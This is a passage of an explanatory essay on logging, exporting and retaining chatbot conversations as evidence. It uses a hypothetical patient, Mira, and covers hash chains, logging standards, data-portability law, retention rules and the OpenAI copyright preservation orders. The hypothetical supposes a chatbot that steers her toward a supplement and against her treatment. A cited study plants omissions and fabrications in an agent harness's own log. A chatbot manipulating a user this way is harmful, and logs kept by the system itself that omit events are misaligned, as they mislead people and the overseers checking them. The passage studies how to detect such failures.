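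Nobody can detect a rewrite by the provider unless someone else has held 05aa from an early date. Zhao makes this a condition for trusting a chain, and some newer drafts include it in their designs. In *Agent Record* (2026), an individual IETF proposal from August, independent witnesses countersign fingerprints and publish their countersignatures outside the log-keeper's control. Stone's *AIVS* (2026) packages a hash-chained log with its signature and a small checking program, so Mira's family could verify the log without relying on the provider's software.

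Birkholz and colleagues put the whole record in a signed envelope instead of chaining its entries. The single signature exposes any change made after signing, but not earlier changes. They require a provider that builds its record during a conversation to sign at the end or at set checkpoints. Checkpoints matter a lot here because Mira might return to the same chat for months, and a provider that signed only at the end could edit the record undetected during that time.

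Birkholz and colleagues mention that a company can also delete content but keep a cryptographic commitment to it, in effect a fingerprint. If provider A did this when it deleted Mira's chats, she could later prove that an entry she had saved in the third month was genuine. She would need an exact copy, not a screenshot, because the fingerprint covers every character of the entry, including identifiers that never appear on the screen.

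### When a valid log is incomplete or false

Hashing or signing a record protects it only from that point on. If the provider has already left out a reply or written a false one, the hash will still match the record.

Zhao cites a recent preprint that tested whether a hash chain can detect false or missing entries in the log of an agent harness, the software that runs an agent. The researchers injected 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that the harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. Because the errors were planted, the result doesn't show how often real logs are false.

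Zhao also proves the point about omissions, and Mira's case illustrates it. Provider C claims that its chatbot never urged her to stop her treatment. A log of three harmless replies could come from either of two histories. In one, the chatbot sent only those three. In the other, it also sent a fourth that told her to stop, and the provider never logged it. The log, its fingerprints and its signatures are identical in both. Anyone who judges the claim from that log alone must reach the same verdict in both, so they can't safely declare the claim supported, which is false in the second history.

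The provider's own log can refute its defence much more easily than establish it, because a single authentic reply that urged her to stop would refute it. Zhao's proof assumes that the company may omit events but never invents them. That assumption is too generous in Mira's case, where the provider might be tempted to invent a warning.

The remedy in both cases is a second record that the provider doesn't write. In Zhao's example, a firm's signed log lists three emails from its agent, but the mail gateway shows four. For the agent that argued with Mira, the second record is the forum's. Comparing it with the agent's log helps to expose a copied ID and also reveals any post missing from the log.

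Besides the log, the only evidence of what was said in a private chat usually comes from Mira's own device. A screenshot of a reply that is missing from the log would suggest an omission, but people can fake screenshots and don't take one of every reply. Independent software on her phone could provide better evidence by sending an outside service the fingerprint of each reply as it appeared. The service would hold no readable text, but it would learn when she was chatting.

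The times in a log deserve the same suspicion. Birkholz and colleagues point out that only the signer vouches for them, so whoever controls the clock can backdate an entry. If the investigator needs to know whether the reply came before Mira cancelled her appointment, a timestamp from an outside service is much stronger evidence.

### Logging standards from industry

Two other efforts are further along than the IETF draft. One is ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard for AI system logging. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage. According to Zhao, it has been at stage 50.20, the final vote, since 28 August. ISO's undated project page, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, lists it as under publication, with up to seven weeks of production left. The other is prEN 18229-1, a European companion that was awaiting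 approval in late September.

Both standards support Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. The duty applies to some uses from December 2027 and to certain products from August 2028. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on what it is for, so a general chatbot that discusses supplements may not be covered. The Act's most detailed list of what to log covers remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. ISO describes its standard as designed for use with a risk management system, but a company can manage its risks well without recording which of two regenerated replies a particular patient believed.

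OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for the data that engineers collect to monitor software. Without common names, a tool for reading logs needs a translation for each team's terms. *OpenInference Semantic Conventions*, from the monitoring company Arize, gives the example of three teams that call the same field `prompt`, `input.text` and `messages[0].content`. According to the database company Greptime (2026), OpenTelemetry's group on generative AI started in April 2024 with fields for the model's name, its response time and the number of tokens used (short pieces of text that a model processes). The group later added separate fields for hidden instructions, messages sent to the model and the model's replies.

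OpenTelemetry handles hidden instructions better than the IETF draft does. But its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists token counts as "recommended" and input messages as "opt-in". An older version told developers not to capture users' words or the model's output by default, partly because they are sensitive and partly because large volumes of text can slow the application down. These are good reasons, but a company could follow the conventions and be able to tell Mira's investigator that chatbot C produced 412 tokens on 14 November, but not what it said.

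OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* includes an identifier that links the messages in one conversation, but the conventions describe a program's call to a model. An engineer who wants to know why a reply took nine seconds needs those details about the call. The investigator needs to know whether Mira saw the whole reply, whether she opened the source, and whether she wrote first or a notification brought her back. Neither the call to the model nor the IETF draft's standard fields would supply those facts.

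### Putting the records of one person together

The providers could each keep their own logs but export them in a shared format when someone has a right to them. The investigator would then merge the files for that one case. Sending all conversations to a single database would save the investigator weeks of requests, but a thief or an intrusive government would also need to get into only one place. A shared format provides most of the benefit with much less of that danger.

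Small disagreements about time can still corrupt a merged timeline. The February draft from Birkholz and colleagues allowed times as plain numbers but defined them as seconds in one place and milliseconds in another. A program that reads seconds as milliseconds will date Mira's November conversation to January 1970. Birkholz and colleagues corrected this in August. An error of 55 years is easy to notice, but a provider's clock that runs ten minutes fast is harder to spot and could reverse the order of two chats on the same evening.

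Translation also breaks signatures, because a signature covers the exact bytes the provider signed, so the investigator should keep the original file alongside the translation. Birkholz and colleagues allow for this by letting a provider sign a log in its native format and label it as such.

Someone also has to work out which records are Mira's. A universal user number would identify them, but it would expose her to the same tracking as a long-lived agent ID. She doesn't need one if she can list her accounts and export or request the records herself. If an investigator collects the records for her, the investigator could give each provider her account name there and a random case number to label its files with. No provider would learn about her accounts with the others, and the number would be useless once the case closed.

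If she has forgotten which accounts she used, her phone could help, provided that it had prepared in advance. It would hold one secret and combine it with each provider's name to compute a different identifier for each:

```
ID for A = H(secret, "provider A")
ID for B = H(secret, "provider B")
```

Without the secret, nobody could tell that the two belonged to the same person. Mira could recompute both and ask each provider for the matching records. But if she loses the secret, or dies without passing it on, her family will have to go back to searching by email address.

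Investigators can also match records by their content. Suppose in the third month Mira pasted an answer from chatbot A into chatbot C and asked whether it was right. Provider A has since deleted its copy, but provider C still has the text in her question, with a date. This is second-hand evidence, since she might have trimmed the answer, but it may be all that survives of her conversation with chatbot A.

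A stranger with access to both logs could use the same technique to work out that two anonymous accounts belonged to one patient. Birkholz and colleagues recommend session identifiers that nobody can link when the records don't need to be connected. They also warn that a signed record can reveal the session, the vendor and the times even when its contents are encrypted. Someone with only that information could still see which chatbot Mira used at three in the morning, and how often.

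Even a correct match only links accounts, and more than one person may use an account. If Mira's sister borrows her tablet and asks chatbot C about the same supplement, the sister's questions go into Mira's log under Mira's name.

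## Keeping one record across many chatbots in the user's own hands

Much of this matching would be unnecessary if Mira kept the record herself. She knows which accounts are hers, and she may remember the evening her sister borrowed the tablet. She would keep copies of her chats with A, B and C in one archive, and an investigator would see only what she chose to hand over. No company would hold a combined file on her. A copy on her own disk would also outlast provider A's 30-day deletion.

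### Four ways to build the archive

| Method | What it captures | What it misses | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic exports | The chats saved in each account | Chats deleted before the export; everything outside the chatbots | Every provider |
| Browser or device recorder | Whatever appears on the screen | Hidden instructions, retrieved memory, other devices | Nobody, unless a site or app blocks it |
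| Personal data store | Whatever people or programs put into it | Everything else | Whoever supplies the data |
| Shared memory server | The notes and chats that connected apps read and write | Apps that don't connect | The maker of every app |

Most people could start with exports today, but the schedule is hard to keep. To catch everything over eighteen months, Mira would need about eighteen exports from A (one every 30 days), three from B (one every six months) and one from C. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, an export can take up to seven days to arrive. If provider A were that slow, she would be safer requesting one every three weeks.

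A recorder comes closest to a full exposure record, because it could also copy the search summaries, the forum agent's posts and the friend's pasted answers as Mira saw them. It would even capture a reply she stopped halfway. But a browser extension would miss what she reads in a phone app, and a recorder that covered the whole phone would copy her friend's private messages without the friend's consent.

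A personal data store is a private space on the user's computer or with a company they trust. It doesn't collect data by itself. Context-use, an open-source tool described in the Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability*, could work with such a store. (The Initiative, or DTI, works with technology companies on moving personal data between services.) The tool runs on the user's computer and turns archives such as ChatGPT conversations and Instagram stories into background information for AI agents.

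Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Protocols and Power*, propose a shared hub for a user's conversations, summaries and tool logs. Apps would connect to it through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking AI systems to tools and data. If Mira's three chatbots all used such a hub, its access log could show whether chatbot C had read the note about her distrust of doctors before it praised the supplement. However, the hub would affect the conversations it recorded. Something she told chatbot A in the third month could shape chatbot C's answer in the seventh, so an investigator could no longer treat the chatbots as separate influences. Moure and colleagues see market incentives as the key challenge and suggest considering penalties for vendors that lock in their users' context.

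### What people can take out and bring in

As of early December 2026, individual ChatGPT users can download a ZIP file with their conversations in JSON, a structured text format, and a viewer that explains the files. If they request the export in the settings, the download link lasts 24 hours. ChatGPT Business and Enterprise accounts have no self-service export, and OpenAI refers those users to whoever manages the workspace. If Mira had asked ChatGPT about her illness on her employer's account, she might have to ask her employer for the chats.

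According to Anthropic's *Export your Claude data*, an export includes conversations, account data and voice recordings, but not the original files users uploaded. A patient who uploaded a blood test for Claude to interpret might therefore get back the interpretation without the test. The download link expires after 24 hours and may work only once, and users cannot start an export from the phone apps. Neither company's help page mentions hidden instructions, model versions or the memory retrieved for each reply, so an export is probably closer to a transcript than to a full interaction log.

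The files can also be hard to read later because their layout varies. Older ChatGPT exports contain a simple chat page instead of the new viewer, and larger exports may split the conversations into numbered files, according to OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts*. A program written for one layout could silently miss conversations stored in another. Tom's Guide's *Your ChatGPT history is worth saving* recommends keeping the original ZIP intact in a clearly dated folder, which is good advice for evidence as well as backups.

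Moving chats to another service became easier in March 2026. ETV Bharat's *Tired Of ChatGPT?* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's announcement of 2 March and Google's of 26 March. It describes Claude's tool as transferring chat history as well as context, but the procedure in Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* covers only memory. The user pastes a prepared request into the old chatbot, asking it to list everything it has stored or learned about them, and then pastes the answer into Claude. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not retain personal details unrelated to work, which could easily include Mira's distrust of doctors.

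Google uses a similar request for memory, and Gemini also accepts whole chat histories from ChatGPT and Claude as ZIP files of up to 5 GB. As of late April 2026, importing was unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. Google uses the imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models, so Mira would be giving a second company her most sensitive conversations. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that Meta also accepts chat files. ChatGPT only lets a user upload an old export into a new chat, where the model can refer to it. This does not restore the old conversations or transfer memories.

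### Moving a memory and keeping a history

Moving a memory to a new chatbot saves Mira from explaining herself again, but an investigator needs an accurate record of who said what, and in what order.

Suppose chatbot C has stored the note "User distrusts doctors and prefers natural remedies." Someone who read only this note would assume Mira already held those views when she started using the chatbot. But the history might show that in the second month she asked only about side effects, the chatbot replied that doctors often dismiss supplements, and she first questioned her own doctor a week later. The note would then present the result of that exchange as a fact about Mira and omit the chatbot's part in it.

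The import request includes instructions to keep the user's words verbatim where possible and to confirm that the list is complete, but these do not remove this problem, because the same chatbot writes the list and confirms it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new prompt forces ChatGPT to reveal everything it knows about you* warns that the method misses custom instructions and that chatbot memories are prone to gaps and errors. For Claude, at least, users can open the stored memory in their settings and read exactly the text that Claude receives. A dated screenshot of that page would be better evidence than a list the chatbot writes on request.

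Even a summary made from a complete archive can contain errors. TechRadar's *I tried Proton's AI Paper Trail tool* describes a journalist uploading their ChatGPT export to a program that uses a language model to profile the user. Some of the profile was uncomfortably accurate, but the section on family was fabricated. An investigator could use such a profile to decide which chats to read first, but not as proof of what they contain.

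Even importing the full chats is a poor way to preserve them, and keeping the untouched ZIP is much safer. Google lets users continue an imported chat in Gemini, so one thread could contain replies from two companies' systems. Gemini marks imported chats with an icon, but the investigator would still have to find where the old system stopped and the new one began. If the user uploads a later export, Gemini overwrites the conversations it imported before.

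### Proposals for a common format

The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI) and the AI company Inflection have published a data model for conversation histories. DTI's *AI & Data Portability* page also sets out plans to extend its vetting of companies that receive personal data to cover AI transfers. *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (DTI, 2025) suggests that AI services may find it easier to import data without first agreeing on a shared model, so a common format may matter less for convenience than it once did. For evidence, though, a fixed format is still better than letting an AI system interpret whatever it receives, because the interpretation could introduce mistakes.

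*Portable AI Memory (PAM)* (Gines, 2026) proposes a file of separate memories. Each memory must include the platform it came from, and can include a pointer to the message that produced it and a label for whether the user said it outright or a model inferred it. With those fields, an investigator could trace the note about Mira's distrust back to its origin. But the pointer is optional, and so are the conversation files it would lead to. An optional signature covers the memories, the owner's ID and the export's ID and date, but not the index of conversations, so a valid signature doesn't guarantee that the conversations are intact.

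Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia (2026), researchers at the software company MacPaw, propose a more elaborate design in *Memory Belongs to the User*. It would store memories in a folder of plain text files that the user can open without a special program. New facts supersede old ones without overwriting them, so a reader can reconstruct the memory as it stood on an earlier date. If chatbot C used this format, the investigator could recover its note as it stood in month seven.

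Their main concern is deletion. When a user deletes something, the system writes a small record, called a tombstone, that lists the item's identifier, the time of deletion and the derived data removed with it. Importing software has to apply the tombstones before it adds anything, so an old backup cannot restore the deleted item. An investigator could learn from a tombstone that Mira had removed a memory on a certain date, but could not recover the text from it.

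Gines treats a memory that the user has retracted differently. Software that imports an update must keep the memory and mark it as retracted. Keeping it helps an investigator but puts Mira at more risk if a hostile person gets the file. I expect most users would assume that "retract" means "delete", so an app that used the format would need to explain the difference.

Neither proposal has become an established standard. Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues acknowledge that their format has two implementations, both by the same author, and one working product. They have built adapters for ChatGPT exports and Claude's memory files, so people can use the format before every provider supports it, but an adapter can convert only what the provider supplied.

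The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has a separate initiative, also called Portable Memory, built around its Human Context Protocol. AI systems would use the protocol to exchange information the user has authorised, and the user could share different parts for different purposes. Mira could show a new doctor her health information but not her work information. But the initiative aims to improve personal AI, and even a well-protected summary of her needs would not show what chatbot C told her in month seven.

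Agents make all these designs harder to apply, because an agent's harness keeps its own memory and files. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) argues that chat histories are fairly easy to locate and describe, but that the personal data used to customise agents is richer and its location is less clear. It calls progress on portability "inconsistent and very incomplete".

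### What the law lets her demand

Article 20 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people receive the personal data they have "provided" to a company in a machine-readable format. It does not specify whether a chatbot's answers count as provided data. *Digging in on personal AI portability* (Data Transfer Initiative, 2024) separates input, output and inferred data. Mira's questions are input and belong at the core of portability. The stored note about her distrust is at least partly inferred, and the Initiative's principles would leave inferred data out. The chatbot's replies are output, which is harder to place.

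*Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026), a blog post from The AI Downside, takes a narrow view of the right, under which it covers data people provide and data observed about them, but often not what the AI generates. On that reading, Mira could insist on getting her questions but not the answers. The argument for including the answers is that her questions make little sense without them, and that a reply beginning "since you distrust doctors" is itself information about her. It also seems odd to leave out half of the conversation if the conversation is hers.

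For now the dispute has little effect on ordinary chats, because OpenAI and Anthropic both let users export their conversations. It would matter a lot if a provider stopped offering exports, or if Mira wanted the provider's inferences about her. She may have more success with the separate right of access.

Article 20 also gives people the right to have their data sent directly from one company to another where this is technically feasible. DTI reports that such transfers have rarely happened, and doubts that technical feasibility is still a plausible excuse. Article 20 requires the first company to send the data but does not require the other to accept it, so Google could launch its import tool without offering it in the countries where people have this right.

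The EU's Digital Markets Act could help more, because it requires the largest platforms, called gatekeepers, to give users continuous, real-time access to the data they provide or generate when using certain designated services. If this applied to provider A, Mira's data store could receive each chat soon after it happened, and the 30-day deletion would no longer matter to her. In March 2026, DTI reported that the Open Markets Institute and others had called on the European Commission to designate virtual assistants and chatbots. Designation would not cover smaller providers, and the argument over whether replies count as the user's data could start again under the Act's different wording.

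### Whether anyone should believe her copy

A JSON export is a text file, so Mira or a relative preparing a lawsuit could remove a warning from it in seconds. An investigator can compare the export with the provider's own log if that log still exists. If the log is gone, Mira's copy is more valuable but also harder to check.

Regular exports partly solve this because they overlap. If Mira exported from provider B at the end of every month, a chat from the third month would appear in six exports before B deleted it. Someone who wanted to remove a warning would have to edit all six. If only one differed, the investigator would know that something had changed, though not necessarily who changed it. Provider A's exports barely overlap, so this check would rarely work for them.

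A better remedy is for the provider to sign each export, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages don't mention signatures. Ideally, the provider would sign each conversation separately and also sign a list of all the conversations in the export. Mira could then hand over her chats about the supplement and withhold the ones about her marriage, and the investigator would know how many she had withheld. The list would omit chats she deleted before exporting, unless the provider also listed deletions. Providers may hesitate to authenticate evidence that people could use against them, but signatures would also protect them from doctored chats.

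A signature doesn't protect Mira if she loses the archive or somebody forces her to open it. Tech and Social Cohesion points out that a readable record of everything a person has told an AI could become a liability at a checkpoint. A controlling partner could demand it just as easily. A combined archive increases these risks because, like a central database, it puts everything in one place.

One possible protection is Selective Memory, an open-source tool from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group. It runs on the user's device, flags possibly sensitive chats in a ChatGPT or Claude export, and lets the user remove or redact them before moving the export to a new service. It uses simple keyword and pattern rules, so it will miss some sensitive passages. Since health is one of its categories, it would probably flag the chats that Mira's investigator needs. Mira could give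 the redacted copy to the new chatbot and keep the original encrypted, preferably somewhere other than her phone.

The hardest problem is that Mira is least likely to keep the record when chatbots influence her most. If she trusts chatbot C more than her doctor in the ninth month, she has no reason to collect evidence about it. She might even delete a chat because its warnings annoyed her. Self-kept archives will therefore come disproportionately from careful people, and may have gaps in the months when the influence was strongest.

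Automatic exports would help with this if she set them up before anything went wrong. At present she would have to request each export and download it within a day. She could have an agent such as OpenClaw do this, but DTI calls giving such agents one's files and passwords "wildly insecure". A provider could instead offer to send a signed, encrypted copy every month to a place she chose, with a trusted relative holding a spare key. She would still have to opt in, and anyone who could log in as her could turn the exports off. For most people who come to harm, the fullest surviving record of those months will probably be the provider's, if it kept one.

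## Deciding how long to keep the records

Whether a provider still has a record depends mostly on its retention period, which is how long it keeps records before deleting them. Anyone studying slow influence wants a long period, so they can trace how Mira's beliefs in the eighteenth month grew out of conversations in the first. Privacy law favours a short one, so that companies don't hold intimate material without a reason. Providers also have to decide before anyone knows which records will matter, as Provider A did with Mira's chats from the third month.

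### What survives of Mira's eighteen months

Mira used three chatbots for 18 months, which makes 54 months of records when each chatbot's months are counted separately. On the last day, A still holds 1 month of records, B holds 6 and C holds 18, so 25 of the 54 remain, or about 46%. This assumes that Mira used all three equally every month.

The losses are very uneven:

| Months | Chatbot-months of use | Surviving | Held by |
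|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | 36 | 12 | C only |
| 13 to 17 | 15 | 10 | B and C |
| 18 | 3 | 3 | A, B and C |

Only a third of the records from the first year survive, all of them at provider C. If C had followed B's six-month rule, the total surviving would be 13 of 54, with none from the first year.

Delay makes this worse. Suppose a provider keeps chats for *r* months, and the first request to stop deleting arrives *d* months after the eighteen months end. The number of months that survive at that provider is:

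```
min(18, max(0, r − d))
```

After a three-month delay, A has no records left, B has three months of records, and C, which never deletes, still has all 18 months. Together they hold 21 of 54 months, or 39%. Three months is not long for a family to realise what has happened and find a lawyer.

The gaps can also mislead an investigator. Provider B's log starts in month 13, when Mira may already be sure that the supplement works. The investigator would see chatbot B answering a convinced user and might conclude that it had only agreed with her, even if it had helped to convince her in month 5, because the records from that month no longer exist.

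Keeping everything for years would be the simple remedy, but each provider would then hold the private conversations of an enormous number of people who never come to harm, and thieves could steal those conversations.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to produce logs, though Mira's chatbots are probably not high-risk. Under Article 19, the company that supplies such a system must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 applies the same minimum to organisations that use the system in their work.

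EU legislators have postponed these duties until at least December 2027. Even if the six-month minimum had already applied to provider A, it would have raised the number of surviving chatbot-months only from 25 to 30, or 56% of the total. Records from the first year would still have survived only at provider C.

The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, but Article 5 requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for their purposes (data minimisation) and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than those purposes require (storage limitation). A company can justify keeping Mira's old chats so that she can reread them. Once she has deleted them, keeping them in case she sues one day is much harder to justify. Article 5 also allows longer storage for scientific research, with safeguards, but this exception would help a study of many users more than an investigation of one.

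Article 17 lets people demand that their data be erased, unless it is needed to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. Article 18 is less well known but may be more useful to Mira, because she can ask a company to keep data it no longer needs if she needs it for a legal claim. The company can then store the data but do little else with it unless she consents. Both provisions help only when somebody already has a claim in mind, and in the third month Mira has no complaint about chatbot A.

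Two early US state laws on companion chatbots, in California and New York, do not require operators to keep conversations. California's SB 243 requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services, and it bars them from including personal information in those reports. New York's law requires operators to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not talking to a human. California lets people sue over injuries that result from a violation, but a user who sues could have no log to use as evidence.

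### What the companies say they keep

For most chatbots, then, the company decides how long to keep the records. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that when a ChatGPT user deletes a chat, it disappears from the account immediately and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days, unless OpenAI has to keep it for legal or security reasons. By default, OpenAI stores chats that the user doesn't delete. A Temporary Chat disappears when the user closes it and follows the same 30-day rule. ChatGPT therefore resembles provider C, except that if Mira deleted a conversation, its record would be treated like provider A's.

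Different rules apply when another company builds a health chatbot on OpenAI's models. OpenAI removes the chatbot's inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, and under a "zero data retention" agreement it never logs them. The chatbot company would then hold the only log, if it made one.

Other companies made different choices in 2025. Anthropic extended retention to five years for consumers who let it train models on their chats and kept its 30-day period for those who refused, so how long the evidence lasts oddly depends on a choice about AI training. Google's Gemini deleted activity after 18 months by default, though users could choose three months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. An 18-month limit would start erasing Mira's first conversations while her investigator was still writing letters.

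Companies revise their retention terms, so an investigator needs every version that applied between the conversation and the request. A missing chat from last year may have been deleted under a policy that has since changed.

### The order to keep deleted chats

A court overrode such a policy in a copyright case against OpenAI. The New York Times and other news organisations had sued the company, alleging among other things that ChatGPT gave users copies of their articles. They wanted users' conversations as evidence, and in January 2025 they asked the court to stop OpenAI deleting any.

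Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused at first, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI had still not said that it would do so without a court order. Her *Order* (Wang, 2025) of 13 May directed the company to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if users had requested the deletion or privacy laws might require it.

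Three days later, in a second *Order*, Wang (2025) declined to reconsider the first. She imagined someone who uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit, and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If many people did that, any sample of the remaining chats would understate the infringement. She left open whether the first order was proportionate, that is, whether its benefit to the case justified its cost and intrusion.

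OpenAI (2025) objected on 3 June. It argued that it already had tens of billions of chats to sample, and that the plaintiffs had produced no evidence that people deleted chats to hide what they had done. It read the plaintiffs' own estimate as implying that at least 99.994% of the data would be irrelevant to their claims. OpenAI also pointed out that the paywall theory made no sense for its business customers, who cannot delete individual logs. The company had told the Times about its deletion policy in February 2024 and had heard no objection for ten months.

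OpenAI was right that nobody had shown that deleted chats differed from retained ones. But nobody could have shown it from the retained chats alone, so Wang had asked for a way to compare the two groups. OpenAI proposed one, and she endorsed it at a hearing on 27 May but left her order in force. *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that she told the parties at the hearing that the order was "not forever". A random sample of deleted chats would probably have been enough to test whether they differed, with far less intrusion.

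The district judge, Sidney Stein, rejected OpenAI's objection on 26 June (MLex, *US judge declines OpenAI's request to lift chat preservation order*, 2025). According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan describe the agreement that the court approved on 9 October. Under it, OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to keep preserving data from certain listed accounts.

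Mira's eighteen months run from May 2025 to October 2026. If provider A had been under the same order, it would have kept her conversations from July 2025, the third month, which its 30-day rule would otherwise have erased. If she lived in London, provider A could still have deleted them under the October agreement. Even if they survived, she could not download them herself. OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can open the material it set aside, and only to meet legal obligations, so Mira would probably need her own court order to get them.

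### The order to hand over 20 million chats

The second dispute was about giving the plaintiffs chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way, which is a separate step from preserving them. The plaintiffs first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million and eventually accepted 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) describes the 20 million as a random selection from December 2022 to November 2024, from which OpenAI would remove identifying details.

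In October 2025 OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' work. The plaintiffs wanted all 20 million, and in November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce them.

The plaintiffs had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were likely to be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million. OpenAI (2025) argued that it was disproportionate to hand over millions of strangers' conversations about their relationships, finances and immigration status to find so few. Wang had relied on an earlier case in which Anthropic produced five million records. OpenAI replied that those records were single prompts with their answers, and that a whole conversation reveals much more about a person.

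The news organisations answered that a protective order already restricted what they could do with the data, and that OpenAI had no reason to assume they would break it. They also noted that OpenAI's privacy policy allows it to use personal data to comply with legal obligations. They had waited months for OpenAI to de-identify the chats, and thought it strange that the company then argued its own process was inadequate.

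Stein upheld the production order on 5 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), he accepted that the smaller sample, the de-identification and the protective order were enough to protect users. OpenAI had relied on a wiretap case, but he found it different because ChatGPT users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily. He also found that chats with no trace of the plaintiffs' articles could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, and that no legal authority required Wang to choose the least burdensome method. Stein wrote that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports.

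OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* confirms that the company complied, with controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant chats. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more conversations. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these as recently discovered. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that they predate a filter OpenAI added to block the reproduction of protected text.

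Search terms could miss relevant chats in Mira's log too. If a provider handed over only the chats that name the supplement, it would leave out one in which the chatbot agreed that doctors never listen to her. The National Law Review article adds that when one side controls the search, the other cannot check whether the results are complete.

Her request would be easier in other respects, because she, or her family with proper authority, would be asking for her own account, and the provider would have little reason to expose strangers. The 20 million chats would be nearly useless to her. Even if OpenAI held only 20 billion conversations, the sample would contain one in a thousand of them, so a person with 300 chats could expect to find 0.3 of them there, without a name attached. Such a sample can help measure how often a chatbot does something, but investigating an individual case requires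 that person's log.

A provider can also keep a log but be unable to find it quickly. OpenAI told the court that it compresses old conversations and moves them offline, leaving only limited metadata, such as the date, searchable. *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI for allegedly misrepresenting what it could search. They also alleged that it had deleted billions of chats or made them unsearchable, according to CADE Project's *New York Times-led group seeks sanctions against OpenAI in copyright case*. OpenAI denies this. In August it urged the judge to reject sanctions that could bar it from relying on the 20 million chats, according to *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026).

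### Keeping less than everything

There are several compromises between keeping every word for years and deleting it after 30 days. The table compares what each would leave of Mira's third-month conversation with chatbot A.

| Design | What the investigator could recover in month 18 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered retention | The time, length and model version | No words |
| Hashes without text | Proof that a saved copy is genuine | Useless without a copy |
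| Sealed storage with split keys | The whole conversation | The text still exists |
| Hold after an incident | Nothing, unless the hold began within 30 days of the chat | Slow influence may involve no incident |
| User choice | The whole conversation, if Mira chose to keep it | She had no reason to choose that |

Under tiered retention, a provider deletes the text of conversations early and keeps less sensitive fields for longer. The investigator could learn that Mira had 40 chats with chatbot A in July, mostly after midnight, and that the model changed on the 19th. That might corroborate her account, but it would not show what chatbot A told her. A topic label such as "stopping treatment" would help a lot, but it would also reveal almost as much about her as the conversation.

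Hashes take up very little space, so provider A could easily keep them after deleting the text. A hash can confirm that a saved copy matches the original, but it can't restore chats that Mira never saved. It can also reveal what she wrote, because someone who suspected that she had typed "I stopped my tablets" could hash that sentence and look for a match. To prevent this, the provider can add a long random number to each message before hashing it, and give Mira the number with her copy.

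Sealed storage preserves the words but restricts who can read them. The provider encrypts each conversation and splits the key among, say, itself, Mira and an independent custodian, so that opening it takes any two of the three. One method treats the key as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Each holder gets a different point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the key, while a single point is consistent with every possible key. Real systems use modular arithmetic, which makes the claim about a single point exact. If Mira lost her share, the provider and custodian could still open the log for a court.

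The material OpenAI set aside in 2025 was less securely sealed, because the company's own staff could open it. Split keys would fix that, but the provider would still need a legal reason to keep the chats, because encrypted chats that somebody can link to Mira remain personal data under the GDPR.

A hold stops deletion once something has gone wrong, and how much it saves depends heavily on when it starts. If Mira asked all three providers for a hold at the end of month nine, provider A would finish with 10 months of chats, B with 15 and C with 18. That is 43 of 54 chatbot-months, or 80%, compared with 25, or 46%, if nobody acted until the end. If only provider C noticed the danger and placed a hold, the total would stay at 25, because C was already keeping everything and wouldn't know about her accounts with the others.

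Letting users choose how long to keep their records respects Mira's wishes better than any rule that applies to everyone. But as with self-kept archives, mostly careful people will use this option, so what survives for everyone else will depend on the default setting.

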